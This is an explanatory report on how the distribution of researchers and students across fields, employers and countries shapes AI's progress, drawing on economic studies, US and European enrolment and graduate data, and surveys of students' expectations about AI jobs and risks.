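# How the allocation of researchers and students shapes the pace and direction of AI

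## What does it mean to say that talent allocation shapes AI?

Talent allocation is the distribution of skilled people across fields, research problems, employers and countries. Economists study it as a possible source of growth, because an economy may grow faster if its most able people invent things rather than collect taxes. In artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is that a fairly small number of people, through what they study, where they work and which problems they take up, affect how fast the technology advances and what it becomes good at. In this loose form, the claim is almost obviously true, since people design AI systems. Establishing how much would change if those people chose differently is much harder, because progress in AI also attracts people to the field.

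There is no agreed definition of AI talent. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that experts at a 2019 workshop struggled to say who counts as an AI practitioner. The *AI Talent Report* from the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) defines AI talent as the human capital necessary for producing AI systems. This includes the scientists and engineers who prepare data and design and train models, as well as chip designers, factory engineers and data-centre technicians on the hardware side. The count depends heavily on the definition. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many of those computer scientists could do the same work.

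### Four margins

In economics, a margin is a boundary that a decision can move someone across. People can move into or out of AI, as when a physicist retrains in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) or a machine-learning graduate joins a hedge fund. Within AI, they can move between problems, such as from speech recognition to robotics. They can also move between employers, such as from a university to a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and between countries. One decision often crosses several margins. For example, a physicist who leaves a university in Paris for an AI company in San Francisco changes field, employer and country at once.

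Only moves into or out of AI change the number of people working on it worldwide. A researcher who changes employer or country affects AI as a whole only if they get more done in the new place, work on something different there, or change what their colleagues do. One place's gain may therefore be another's loss. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) cites evidence that subsidies for research and development (R&D) often simply moved scientists from one American state to another. Funding can also grow faster than the supply of scientists. *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (Van Reenen, 2022) recounts a finding that scientists' wages rose substantially when US federal R&D spending increased, which suggests that part of the money bought the same research at a higher price.

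*The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting, describes how the field's rapid early progress came through a small group of talented researchers. It offers a small example of the effects of movement between countries, because where the field developed depended partly on where individuals went. Graduate students of the meteorologist Syono emigrated to the United States, while Rossby moved to Sweden. This is a historical interpretation with no comparison case, so it cannot show how the field would have developed had they stayed.

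### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast AI capabilities improve, whatever people use them for. Direction is which methods, capabilities, applications and risks researchers work on.

Suppose an engineer leaves an online retailer for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, and makes all of its training runs 10% cheaper. If the company spends the savings evenly across its projects, they all speed up and the mix stays the same, so her move changes only the pace of AI. Now suppose a researcher at the same company stops studying bias in products already on sale and starts testing new models before their release. Capabilities improve at the same rate, but the company has one less person working on one risk and one more working on another, so only the direction changes. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)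 describes a similar pattern, in which corporate safety research tends to concentrate on aligning and testing models before deployment and pays less attention to problems, such as bias, that arise in use.

Most real moves affect both pace and direction, and a change of direction can alter pace later if the newly favoured method works better than the old one. But evidence about one effect does not settle the other. Even if a thousand extra researchers barely accelerated AI, they might change which problems it solves first.

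### Where people enter the making of a model

AI progress draws on people, computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms (the procedures by which a system learns and calculates). Lists of these inputs vary slightly. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) names hardware, software, data, talent and funding, but funding matters mainly because it buys the rest.

A general-purpose model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a usable format. In pre-training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts this material well, which takes a great deal of compute. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks.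 Capability gains increasingly come from this "post-training" work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Testing, release, monitoring and updates follow, though the stages overlap and developers go back and forth between them.

A single improvement to an AI model can require several people's work. A researcher might suspect that a model would do better at mathematics if worked solutions came late in its training rather than early. To test this, she trains two small models that differ only in when the solutions appear, and she must judge how small the models can be while still giving results that apply to large ones. Her trials use research compute, meaning computing power for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. If the method works, engineers have to make it run reliably across thousands of chips. Evaluators then check whether the finished model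 improved, whether some other skill got worse, and whether it can now do something dangerous.

Algorithms are largely the work of earlier researchers, so they are less separate from people than the list of inputs suggests. Data depends on people too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning require large amounts of human labelling, which discussions of "AI talent" usually leave out.

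According to CEA's figures, labour makes up about 29 to 49 percent of the total costs of laboratories that train frontier models. But this share is not enough to estimate how much slower AI would advance with a tenth fewer researchers, because that depends on how far compute can replace them.

### The delay between a choice and its effect

A student who began a four-year bachelor's degree in 2026 will finish around 2030. If she goes on to a doctorate, she will finish in the mid-2030s. For example, the Danish timetable in Akcigit and colleagues, a two-year master's and then a three-year doctorate, would have her finish around 2035.

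Governments that want more researchers also have to wait for universities to expand their intake. Denmark told its universities in the early 2000s to take in more doctoral students, but annual intake, which had been stable at about 1,200 up to 2002, reached about 2,400 only in 2012. Akcigit and colleagues built a growth model, fitted it to Danish data and compared ways of spending the same public money. R&D subsidies worked soonest, because existing researchers could use them to buy equipment straight away. Education subsidies took about nine years to overtake them but eventually did more, raising the long-run growth rate by 9.6 percent of its starting value, against 6.4 percent for a 10 percent R&D subsidy. In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) similarly conclude from their reading of the evidence that tax credits and public funding do best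 in the short run, while the supply of skilled people matters in the longer run.

Other routes can increase the supply of researchers faster. Workers with suitable training can switch in from other industries, and Van Reenen points out that immigration can very quickly bring in skilled people whose education another country has paid for. CEA notes that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. Doctoral students also do research long before they graduate. In *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus studied 2,300 science and engineering departments at 100 large American universities between 1973 and 1998 and found that graduate students were central to producing new knowledge. So a surge in first-year enrolment can do little for the pace of AI before the end of the decade, but a surge in job changes could affect it within months.

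### Why correlation misleads

The number of people in AI and the capabilities of AI systems can rise together even if the people caused little of the rise in capabilities. *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) starts from the premise that people choose the occupations that pay most for their abilities. If so, a breakthrough that makes AI profitable will draw more people into the field, and the number of researchers will rise with progress through reverse causation, even if the newcomers achieve nothing.

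The American labour market fits this explanation, since employers sought more AI workers and paid them more. CEA found that job listings asking for AI skills grew by 257 percent between 2015 and 2023, while all listings grew by 52 percent. Salaries for AI professionals rose by 10 to 13 percent between 2021 and 2022, according to one survey. A third factor can also drive both sides of the correlation. Cheaper chips, for instance, would make better models possible and the field more attractive.

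Murphy and his co-authors found that across 91 countries, an extra 10 percent of college enrolment in engineering was associated with growth about half a percentage point a year faster between 1970 and 1985. When they accounted for investment, primary schooling, government consumption and political upheaval, the association disappeared in the full sample. Among the 55 countries with the most students, it shrank to less than half its former size and fell just short of statistical significance. Countries with many engineers also invested more and schooled more children, and Murphy and his co-authors conceded that they did not know which factor was driving the others. Their result is consistent with talent driving growth, but it would look much the same if good economic conditions produced both the engineers and the growth.

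### What would count as causal evidence

Better evidence requires a change in the supply of people that progress itself did not cause, and an estimate of what would have happened without that change (a counterfactual). Researchers can rarely assign scientists to fields at random, so they look for natural experiments, in which politics, geography or luck approximates random assignment.

Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish scientists provides evidence that where researchers go affects what gets invented. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the fields of chemists who emigrated to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. To check whether émigrés had simply taken up work that was already booming in America, they also predicted the émigré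 fields from the specialities that dismissed chemists had held before 1933, which American demand after their arrival could not have influenced. They still found a substantial increase. They found that the gain came mostly from new researchers whom the émigrés drew into their fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive, which suggests that one researcher's move can lead others to move too.

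Other natural experiments mostly support the same conclusion. In a Finnish study that Van Reenen reviews, the founding of three technical universities led to about 20 percent more US patents by Finnish inventors. In Italy, a change in enrolment requirements increased the number of science and engineering graduates and then innovation, but many of the graduates went into finance. The US lotteries for skilled-worker visas come closest to a true experiment because chance decides who gets in. They showed smaller effects than an earlier comparison based on changes in visa policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, publications by American mathematicians fell. Van Reenen suspects this happened because the size of journals and departments was fixed, and he still judges that skilled immigration raises innovation. None of this evidence comes from modern AI, where access to compute may limit newcomers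 more than journal space limited mathematicians.

The effect of giving someone a grant or a job depends on what they would have done without it. A comparison of scientists just above and just below the cut-off for large grants from the US National Institutes of Health found that winning raised a scientist's output by only about 7 percent, or one extra publication over five years, possibly because many who narrowly missed found money elsewhere. Similarly, a candidate rejected by an AI company will usually do related work somewhere else, so hiring them may make less difference than it seems.

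### Average and marginal effects

The average effect of researchers is their total contribution divided by their number. The marginal effect is what one additional researcher adds, and it can be much smaller. In Denmark, 9.8 percent of people with doctorates have a patent, compared with 0.7 percent of those with only a college degree. Doctoral students differed from other people to begin with, so the gap does not mean that turning a college graduate into a doctor multiplies the chance of invention by fourteen.

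Akcigit and colleagues found that as Denmark doubled its intake of doctoral students, the average score of new students on an intelligence test for military conscripts fell. The larger cohorts produced more innovation in total but less per person, so the extra students added less than the existing average would have predicted.

How far the marginal effect falls short depends on how discoveries add up. In the Danish model, growth comes from the combined ideas of all researchers, so a less talented recruit still contributes. Murphy and colleagues use a starker rule for firms: this period's technology equals last period's multiplied by the ability of the single best entrepreneur,

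s(t) = s(t − 1) × A_max(t − 1).

If growth depends only on the most able person, adding a thousand ordinary entrants changes nothing, but losing that person slows the whole economy. AI research presumably lies somewhere between this case and one in which everyone's contributions add up, and where it lies greatly affects the value of training more people.

Additional researchers can also be as able as existing ones. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) notes that white men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. As Van Reenen reports it, the paper estimates that less discrimination against women and Black people accounts for 40 percent of the growth in US output per person over that period. Van Reenen also describes evidence that very able children from poor families often never become inventors because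 they never meet any. Removing such barriers can bring in people who would have ranked among the strongest applicants, whereas adding doctoral places admits lower-ranked applicants from the existing pool.

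## Are students and researchers moving into machine learning?

Researchers have been moving into machine learning for more than a decade, and doctoral students have followed. The trend among undergraduates is less clear. Since 2024, fewer students at American universities have been majoring in computer science, where universities usually teach machine learning, but enrollment has grown in courses and degrees with "artificial intelligence" in the title. The number of graduates can rise even as enrollment falls, because people graduating now chose their subject years ago.

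### Fewer entrants, record numbers of graduates

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is an annual survey of departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computing. It found that new enrolments in computer science fell between 2024 and 2025, by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15.0% for doctorates. Yet in the academic year 2024–25 the departments awarded a record 1,351 doctorates in computer science, 16.1% more than a year earlier and 50.6% more than in 2020. These figures come only from departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, so changes in which departments responded do not affect them.

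The fall among new bachelor's students is less certain than the fall among graduate students, because it depends on which departments and subjects are counted. The Computing Research Association also compared all the departments that reported in both 2024 and 2025, this time including students of computer engineering and information. The number of new bachelor's students then rose by 1.2%, from 38,837 to 39,313, while new master's students still fell by 15.0% and new doctoral students by 12.8%.

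A shortage of applicants probably did not cause the fall in new doctoral students. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* chapter, international applications to the fixed cohort rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. Some of the rise may come from each person applying to more departments. Even so, departments enrolled fewer students from far more applications, which points to limits on places, money or visas. KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) reports that federal policies disrupted the student visa process and that the government cancelled billions of dollars meant for research universities.

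How much research is lost depends on why the students are missing. If departments cut places and rank their applicants well, they turn away the weakest candidates, so research output should fall by less than 15%. This is the reverse of what happened when Denmark doubled its doctoral intake. But a visa refusal can stop the best candidate as easily as the weakest.

The smaller classes will reach the labour market first at master's level, because those degrees are short. Total master's enrolment in computer science had already fallen by about 26% in 2025, to 26,367. The Computing Research Association attributes this partly to visa problems and partly to the graduation of the very large classes that entered in 2021 and 2022. It does not expect the number of new doctorates to fall until the early 2030s.

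### Why the published figures differ

National data cover many more colleges than the Taulbee Survey does. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects records from institutions that enrol 97% of students at American degree-granting colleges eligible for federal student aid. Its Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2025 at every level and in every type of institution. *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), also from the Clearinghouse, reports that undergraduate enrolment in the field at four-year institutions fell by 8.1% to about 606,000. Graduate enrolment fell by 14.0% to about 190,000.

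The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a steeper fall of 11% for undergraduates at four-year universities over the same year. The figures are compatible because the 11% refers to computer science as a major, while the 8.1% refers to the whole official category of computer and information sciences. If computer science, the largest major, shrank faster than the category, the other majors combined must have shrunk more slowly or grown. By spring 2026, however, nearly every major group in the category was shrinking, and the category's undergraduate enrolment at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower than a year before, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

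The number of new students also changes faster than the total number of students. In the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* chapter, new computer science majors fell by 12.9%, from 23,712 to 20,664. Total enrolment, which includes about four years of entrants, fell by only 4.1%, to 122,555. New majors were still 19% above their 2020 level, and total enrolment was 27.7% above.

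Students who start and then leave reduce the total further. Of those who began a bachelor's degree in computer science in autumn 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, the lowest rate among the ten most popular fields that the National Student Clearinghouse tracks. The rate for engineering was 93.1%.

Enrollment trends differ a great deal between universities. *Computer science degrees may be losing their charm* (Monsanto, 2026) reports that the number of new computer science freshmen at the Georgia Institute of Technology fell 35% between 2022 and 2025. Carnegie Mellon University described its numbers as steady, and the University of California, Berkeley, said that interest remained strong. The drop at Georgia Tech is notable because the university produced more master's graduates and doctorates in 2024 than any other American university, on Stanford HAI's broad definition of AI-software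 degrees.

The national decline steepened in autumn 2026. Computer science undergraduate enrolment at four-year institutions fell 12.4% in one year, according to preliminary Clearinghouse data reported in Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026). Graduate enrolment fell by more than 10%, according to Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026), which also reports two-year declines of 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students.

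These numbers come from only 46% of the institutions that report to the Clearinghouse, which plans to publish final figures in January 2027. They also do not quite match the final figures for 2025. For undergraduates, a fall of 8.1% followed by one of 12.4% makes a two-year fall of 19.5%, slightly more than the published 18.4%. The same calculation for graduate students gives about 23%, less than the published 27.1%. The preliminary and final reports use different sets of institutions, so the size of the decline may still change by a few points, but it is unlikely to become an increase.

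Part of the 2026 decline was already certain in 2025. Students stay enrolled for about four years, and the older classes were larger than the new ones replacing them. Total enrolment would therefore keep shrinking for a while even if the number of new students stopped falling.

### Where the missing majors went

Some students who would once have studied computer science are choosing related subjects instead. Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering* summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of National Student Clearinghouse data for autumn 2025, which found that computer science had lost 54,000 students in a year. Data science and data analytics, both interdisciplinary majors, together had more than 35,000 students, up from a few hundred in 2020. Including graduate students, the Clearinghouse counts nearly 80,000.

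Data science and analytics gained 35,000 students over five years, while computer science lost 54,000 in one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If data science and analytics grew evenly, they gained about 7,000 students a year, which would offset roughly an eighth of the loss. The true share may be higher, since new majors often grow fastest once many universities offer them. But they also grew in the years up to 2024, when computer science was itself expanding, so not every data science student is one that computer science lost.

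Undergraduate engineering enrolment rose over the same period, by 7.3% in autumn 2025 and by over 6% in the preliminary data for 2026. In autumn 2025, mechanical engineering grew by 11% and electrical engineering by 14%. Students who choose electrical engineering may still end up in AI, for instance as chip designers. The idea that computer science lost students to engineering is an inference from computer science enrolment falling while engineering enrolment rose, because none of these datasets follows individual students from one intended major to another.

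AI majors can explain very little of the 8.1% fall, because the government's code for AI degrees belongs to the same broad category as computer science. A student who picks AI over computer science leaves that category's total unchanged. Stanford HAI notes that very few universities use the AI code, and most place such students under general computer science. AI majors could account for some of the gap between the 8.1% and 11% figures, but only where universities report them separately.

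The University of California is an example of how AI majors can be popular but still small. TechSpot reports that 12,652 undergraduates across the university's campuses were majoring in computer science in 2025, 6% fewer than the year before. Numbers fell at almost every campus except San Diego, which had introduced California's first undergraduate major in AI. About one in five applications to San Diego's computer science department over two years went to the AI programme. Thubron's *Move over, computer science* reports that 150 first-year students enrolled in it.

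San Diego deliberately limited its first classes, so the figure of 150 is a poor measure of demand. Limits on places distort the figures for computer science too. Berkeley changed how students declare the major, and its spokesperson said this may have added to the slowdown there. At Northwestern University, students from other departments wanted computing classes even before ChatGPT's release in 2022 but sometimes found no room.

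The Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026) reports that Northwestern's computer science department doubled its staff during the boom. Fewer new students now choose computer science, so the department has room to teach more students from other subjects. It already offers a popular AI minor and is adding a major. Virginia Commonwealth University has created an AI minor for students outside computer science. One of them, a psychology student with no background in coding, hopes it will help her study behaviour at work.

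Courses like these spread knowledge of AI widely, but they add few people who can build it. Stanford HAI makes the same distinction between AI literacy, which means understanding how the technology works and its risks, and AI education, which adds the technical skill to build it. A psychology graduate with an AI minor may use language models well in her research, but she would need several more years of mathematics and programming before she could take over a training run at a frontier developer. Growth in AI minors is therefore better evidence that other fields are adopting AI than that AI research is gaining people.

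### What the rise in AI graduates counts

Graduate numbers seem to be moving in the opposite direction from enrolments. Stanford HAI reports that the number of people earning master's degrees in AI-software subjects in the United States rose by 82% between 2022 and 2024. But this category, which comes from the White House report on AI talent, is very broad. It includes computer programming and computational and applied mathematics as well as artificial intelligence, and few of its roughly 95,000 master's graduates in 2024 will have specialised in machine learning.

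The growth was also concentrated in the first year. The number of AI-software graduates rose by 82% over the two years but by only 17% between 2023 and 2024, so it must have risen by about 56% between 2022 and 2023. The number of American master's graduates across information and communication technology (ICT) rose by almost the same proportion that year, 55%, from 55,706 to 86,301. The AI-software figure therefore mostly reflects growth in computing degrees of all kinds, and gives little reason to think that students were choosing AI over other parts of computing.

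The 82% rise in master's graduates is also limited as evidence because the class of 2024 chose its degrees before the current excitement about AI. A student who finished a two-year master's degree in spring 2024 started in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Two-thirds of these graduates came from abroad, and they enrolled during an expansion in foreign enrolment that has since reversed. The rise in graduates reflects that expansion, and the recent fall in new students reflects its reversal.

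### Doctorates and papers in AI

Doctorates are a clearer sign of movement into AI because departments record each PhD graduate's research specialty, which official degree codes mostly miss. In Stanford HAI's series, which draws on the Taulbee Survey, the number of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada rose from 123 in 2015 to 362 in 2022 and 442 in 2024. The series includes only graduates whose first job was in a company, a university or government, and the number of departments that respond can vary, but these gaps cannot easily explain a more than threefold rise in nine years. In 2025, specialties related to AI and machine learning again made up the largest share of new computing doctorates, according to the Computing Research Association.

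Students who began a PhD in 2019 or 2020 account for much of the recent growth, since a North American PhD commonly takes five years or more. Departments admitted large classes in the following two years, with a peak of 1,714 new computer science students in the fixed cohort in 2021. These students should keep the number of new AI PhDs high for a few more years, after which the 1,446 students who entered in 2025 will begin to graduate. It is unknown how many of them will choose AI, and a department that admits fewer students could still produce as many AI PhDs as before if it cut other specialties.

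Publication counts include the work of established researchers as well as students. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications worldwide in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, when AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications. The number grew by 6.3% in 2024, somewhat slower than the average of almost 9% a year since 2013. About 196,000 of the 2024 publications, or roughly three-quarters, were labeled "machine learning", many of them along with other labels such as computer vision.

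The number of AI papers is an imperfect measure of how many people work in the field. Researchers can publish more papers each year, or list more co-authors on each one, without anyone new entering the field. A computer program sorted the publications by their titles and abstracts, so a database specialist's papers may be counted as AI once she starts calling her work "learned indexing", even if the work itself has changed little. Still, AI accounts for two-fifths of computer science papers, so it almost certainly takes up a very large share of computer scientists' time.

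Conference attendance also indicates a large community, but not its exact size. Major AI conferences drew about 101,000 attendees in 2025, a total that counts anyone who attended two conferences twice. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had about 26,400, more than twice as many as ICLR, the next largest. Several conferences have moved fully or partly online in recent years, which makes attendance cheaper and harder to measure. Some of the growth since 2010 may therefore come from people who were already in the field but would not have travelled.

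### Europe, China and India

The fall in new enrolments was found in North America, and comparable data for other regions are older. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has counted ICT graduates up to 2023. The following table shows the number of graduates in 2023 and the change since 2022, using OECD figures reproduced by Stanford HAI.

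| Country | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 122,814 (+5.5%) | 86,301 (+54.9%) | 2,874 (+4.2%) |
| United Kingdom | 20,703 (+1.3%) | 27,624 (+27.4%) | 1,218 (+5.4%) |
| Germany | 21,504 (+0.7%) | 12,650 (+1.2%) | 1,004 (−0.4%) |
| France | 11,516 (+10.0%) | 15,233 (+9.3%) | 830 (+13.2%) |

The number of master's degrees grew most in the United States and also grew strongly in Britain. Degree numbers hardly rose at any level in Germany, while in France they rose steadily at all three levels. Together the three European countries produced slightly more doctorates than the United States, 3,052 against 2,874. The European graduates, like the American ones, chose their courses before 2023, so the table cannot show whether European students have since begun to avoid computing.

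The OECD figures leave out China and India, which probably produce very large numbers of computing graduates. Publications give an indirect view of both countries. According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. The database listed no country for another 39.3%, so these shares are too low, and their order could change if the missing papers came mainly from one region. Even so, they suggest that American enrolment is an unreliable measure of the world's supply of AI researchers. A 15% fall in new doctoral students at North American departments could coincide with growth worldwide.

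### Earlier slumps

American computer science enrolment also fell in the later 1980s and again after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s. TechSpot calls the University of California's decline the first sustained one since that second slump. Enrolment recovered from that slump, and American universities awarded about five times as many four-year computer science degrees in 2024 as in 2008, according to the *Washington Post* analysis that Slashdot summarises.

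The present decline therefore begins from a much higher level. Even after two years of losses, the University of California had nearly twice as many computer science majors in 2025 as a decade earlier. If new enrolments kept falling by 12.9% a year from their 2024 peak, they would reach a quarter of that peak in about ten years.

The job market also differs from that of the early 2000s, when investment collapsed across the internet industry. Investment in AI is now growing quickly, but graduates are struggling to find junior programming jobs. Higher Ed Dive cites an unemployment rate of 7% among recent computer science graduates in 2024, about three percentage points above the overall rate. Enrolment may therefore not recover until employers want beginners again, even if AI companies keep expanding.

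Even a temporary slump in computing enrolments would leave a gap in the supply of graduates. A student who avoids computing in 2026 might study engineering and move into machine learning later, as physicists and mathematicians already do. But if new enrolments recover only in 2028, the larger classes will not graduate until the 2030s.

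## What do students expect of AI, and does it change what they study?

In recent polls, American and British students more often expect AI to take away jobs and opportunities than to create them, and about one in six American college students say they have changed majors because of AI. Pollsters have rarely asked students when they expect AI to match human abilities or how dangerous they think it will be. It is unclear how much these beliefs explain the recent fall in computer science enrolment, because visa problems and a weak job market for junior programmers could also have reduced it.

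### When students expect human-level AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Harvard in April 2024, when GPT-4 and Claude 3 powered the most advanced chatbots. For the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) invited all of the university's undergraduates through email lists, and 326 replied. Excluding those who failed an attention check left 273. The researchers give no response rate. Computer science students were overrepresented, and even a random sample of 273 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

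About 40% of the students expected AI to be "more capable than humans in almost all regards" within 30 years. Among the 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI, about half expected this, a difference that would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.024). The class may have persuaded them, or students who already expected rapid progress may have been more likely to take it.

Hirabayashi and colleagues point out that the students with an AI class roughly agree with Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers, which gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans in all tasks by 2047. The comparison is loose, because the share of people who agree with a statement is not a probability. If students agreed whenever they thought the event more likely than not, the typical student in this group expected it around 2054, seven years later than the researchers' date. The researchers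 also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for the full automation of tasks or occupations running from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

People who work on AI risk expect human-level AI much sooner. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In February 2026, their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That is easier to reach than AI that beats people at every task, so the different definitions could explain some of the 14 years between 2033 and 2047. Selection probably explains some of the rest because, as a commenter on the survey pointed out, people who doubt that AGI is close are unlikely to attend such a summit.

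A median date also doesn't show how unsure a single forecaster can be. Another commenter noted that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures project, which is known for predicting very rapid progress, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Whether or not a student expects human-level AI within 30 years, their view is therefore well within the range of expert opinion.

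It is unclear whether students expect AI advances sooner than they did in 2024. At Harvard, 85% had been surprised by how good AI had become in the previous few years. But in *dvd's Shortform*, a university teacher who covers AI risk in class reports that current undergraduates do not think progress has been rapid. They felt that chatbots had barely improved since GPT-4, and watching a newer coding tool at work did not change their minds because they did not know what an older one could do. These are one teacher's impressions of one group of students, but they suggest that students who use AI mainly as a chatbot may miss advances that professional programmers notice.

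### How students rate the dangers

The Harvard survey also asked students whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with two other groups that saw the same wording. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, 93% of 89 attendees agreed when asked before it began. The attendees had chosen to come, so their answers mostly show who attends such events.

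We can't infer how likely students think extinction is from their agreement with the statement, because a student who puts the risk at 1% might still call it a global priority. The safety leaders gave probabilities, and their median was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Extinction came up much less often when students described their concerns in their own words. Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted 134 answers about the biggest worries and found that 44 concerned job losses and 9 concerned extinction. In dvd's classes, students tended to see arguments about catastrophe as distractions from jobs and the environment. Nearly all of them would have been happy to pause AI, but none because of the risk of catastrophe.

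People who know more about the field seem to be more concerned about AI. Harvard students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree with the extinction statement (p = 0.005). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) found that AI experts who knew least about safety research worried least about catastrophe. In both cases, people who were already worried may have chosen to learn more.

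### What students fear for their careers

Three larger polls focused on work and study. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29, some of them college students. For *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a higher-education charity, surveyed 3,801 American students. The respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the survey has no response rate in the usual sense. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 students in Great Britain and weighted the answers by gender, age and level of course. Neither King's nor the Institute of Politics gives a response rate with its main findings.

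| Survey | Date and students | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024, 273 at Harvard | Are you worried that generative AI will harm your career plans? | About 45% agreed |
| Gallup | October 2025, 3,801 in the US | Have you changed your major because of AI's potential impact? | 16% had |
| Harvard Institute of Politics | November 2025, college students in the US sample | Will AI create more opportunities for you or take more away? | 45% take away, 16% create |
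| King's College London | April 2026, 1,000 in Great Britain | Will AI have made the job market much tougher by the time current students graduate? | 60% agreed, 14% disagreed |

British students were especially pessimistic about first jobs. In the King's survey, 63% thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and 62% expected it to replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three. Only 26% of employers expected to replace that many in their own organisations. Their question was slightly different from the students', because it covered only their own organisations, and they may expect cuts mainly at other firms.

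The answers also depend on the wording. When King's asked students to choose between two descriptions of the future, 55% chose the one in which AI eliminates far more jobs than it creates. But 51% of the same students agreed with a separate statement that AI would create new jobs to make up for those lost, so at least a few percent must have endorsed both. And 56% were excited about new job opportunities from AI. Many students probably have no settled forecast and respond to whichever possibility the question brings to mind.

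### Three motives

A student who fears losing an entry-level job has a reason to avoid programming, which AI already does well. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports the Gallup results by subject, with 70% of technology students having thought at least a fair amount about changing major because of AI, compared with 52% of engineering students and 54% of humanities students. If many of the technology students switch, fewer people will finish computing degrees, and some of those who leave would have gone on to AI research.

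Other students see AI as a growing field and want to join it. About 14% of bachelor's students told Gallup that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, slightly more than the 12% who cited worry about its effect on jobs. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 13% of students who switched major because of AI moved into technology, fewer than moved into social sciences (26%) or business (17%). Since 16% of students had switched for this reason, those who moved into technology made up about 2% of all students. The number who left technology is unknown, so the subject may have gained or lost students overall.

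A third motive is the belief that little time remains to influence AI. For someone who expects AGI by 2033, a bachelor's degree and a doctorate would take up most of the remaining time, so they might prefer to start work now, at an AI company or on reducing AI's risks. This motive mainly affects when people enter the field. A student who leaves university at 20 can contribute years sooner but may never get the training a doctorate provides.

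In a few published cases, students have given AGI as a reason for leaving university. Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, quotes a former MIT student: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." Her stated reason was fear of dying rather than a wish to influence AI. Landymore adds that many college students are dropping out to join AI startups, which suggests they are attracted to the field.

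A student can also have more than one motive. In a forum post called *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student who expected to graduate in 2028 was considering dropping out or changing major. The student thought existing AI might make the job market too competitive by then, and also believed AGI was approaching quickly. There appears to be no reliable count of students who leave because of AGI, and enrolment records don't show why students drop out.

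### The cobweb model

Even students who respond sensibly to pay can produce shortages followed by gluts, because they choose a subject years before they can work in it. Economists call this pattern a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) uses it to study the American engineering market between 1948 and 1972.

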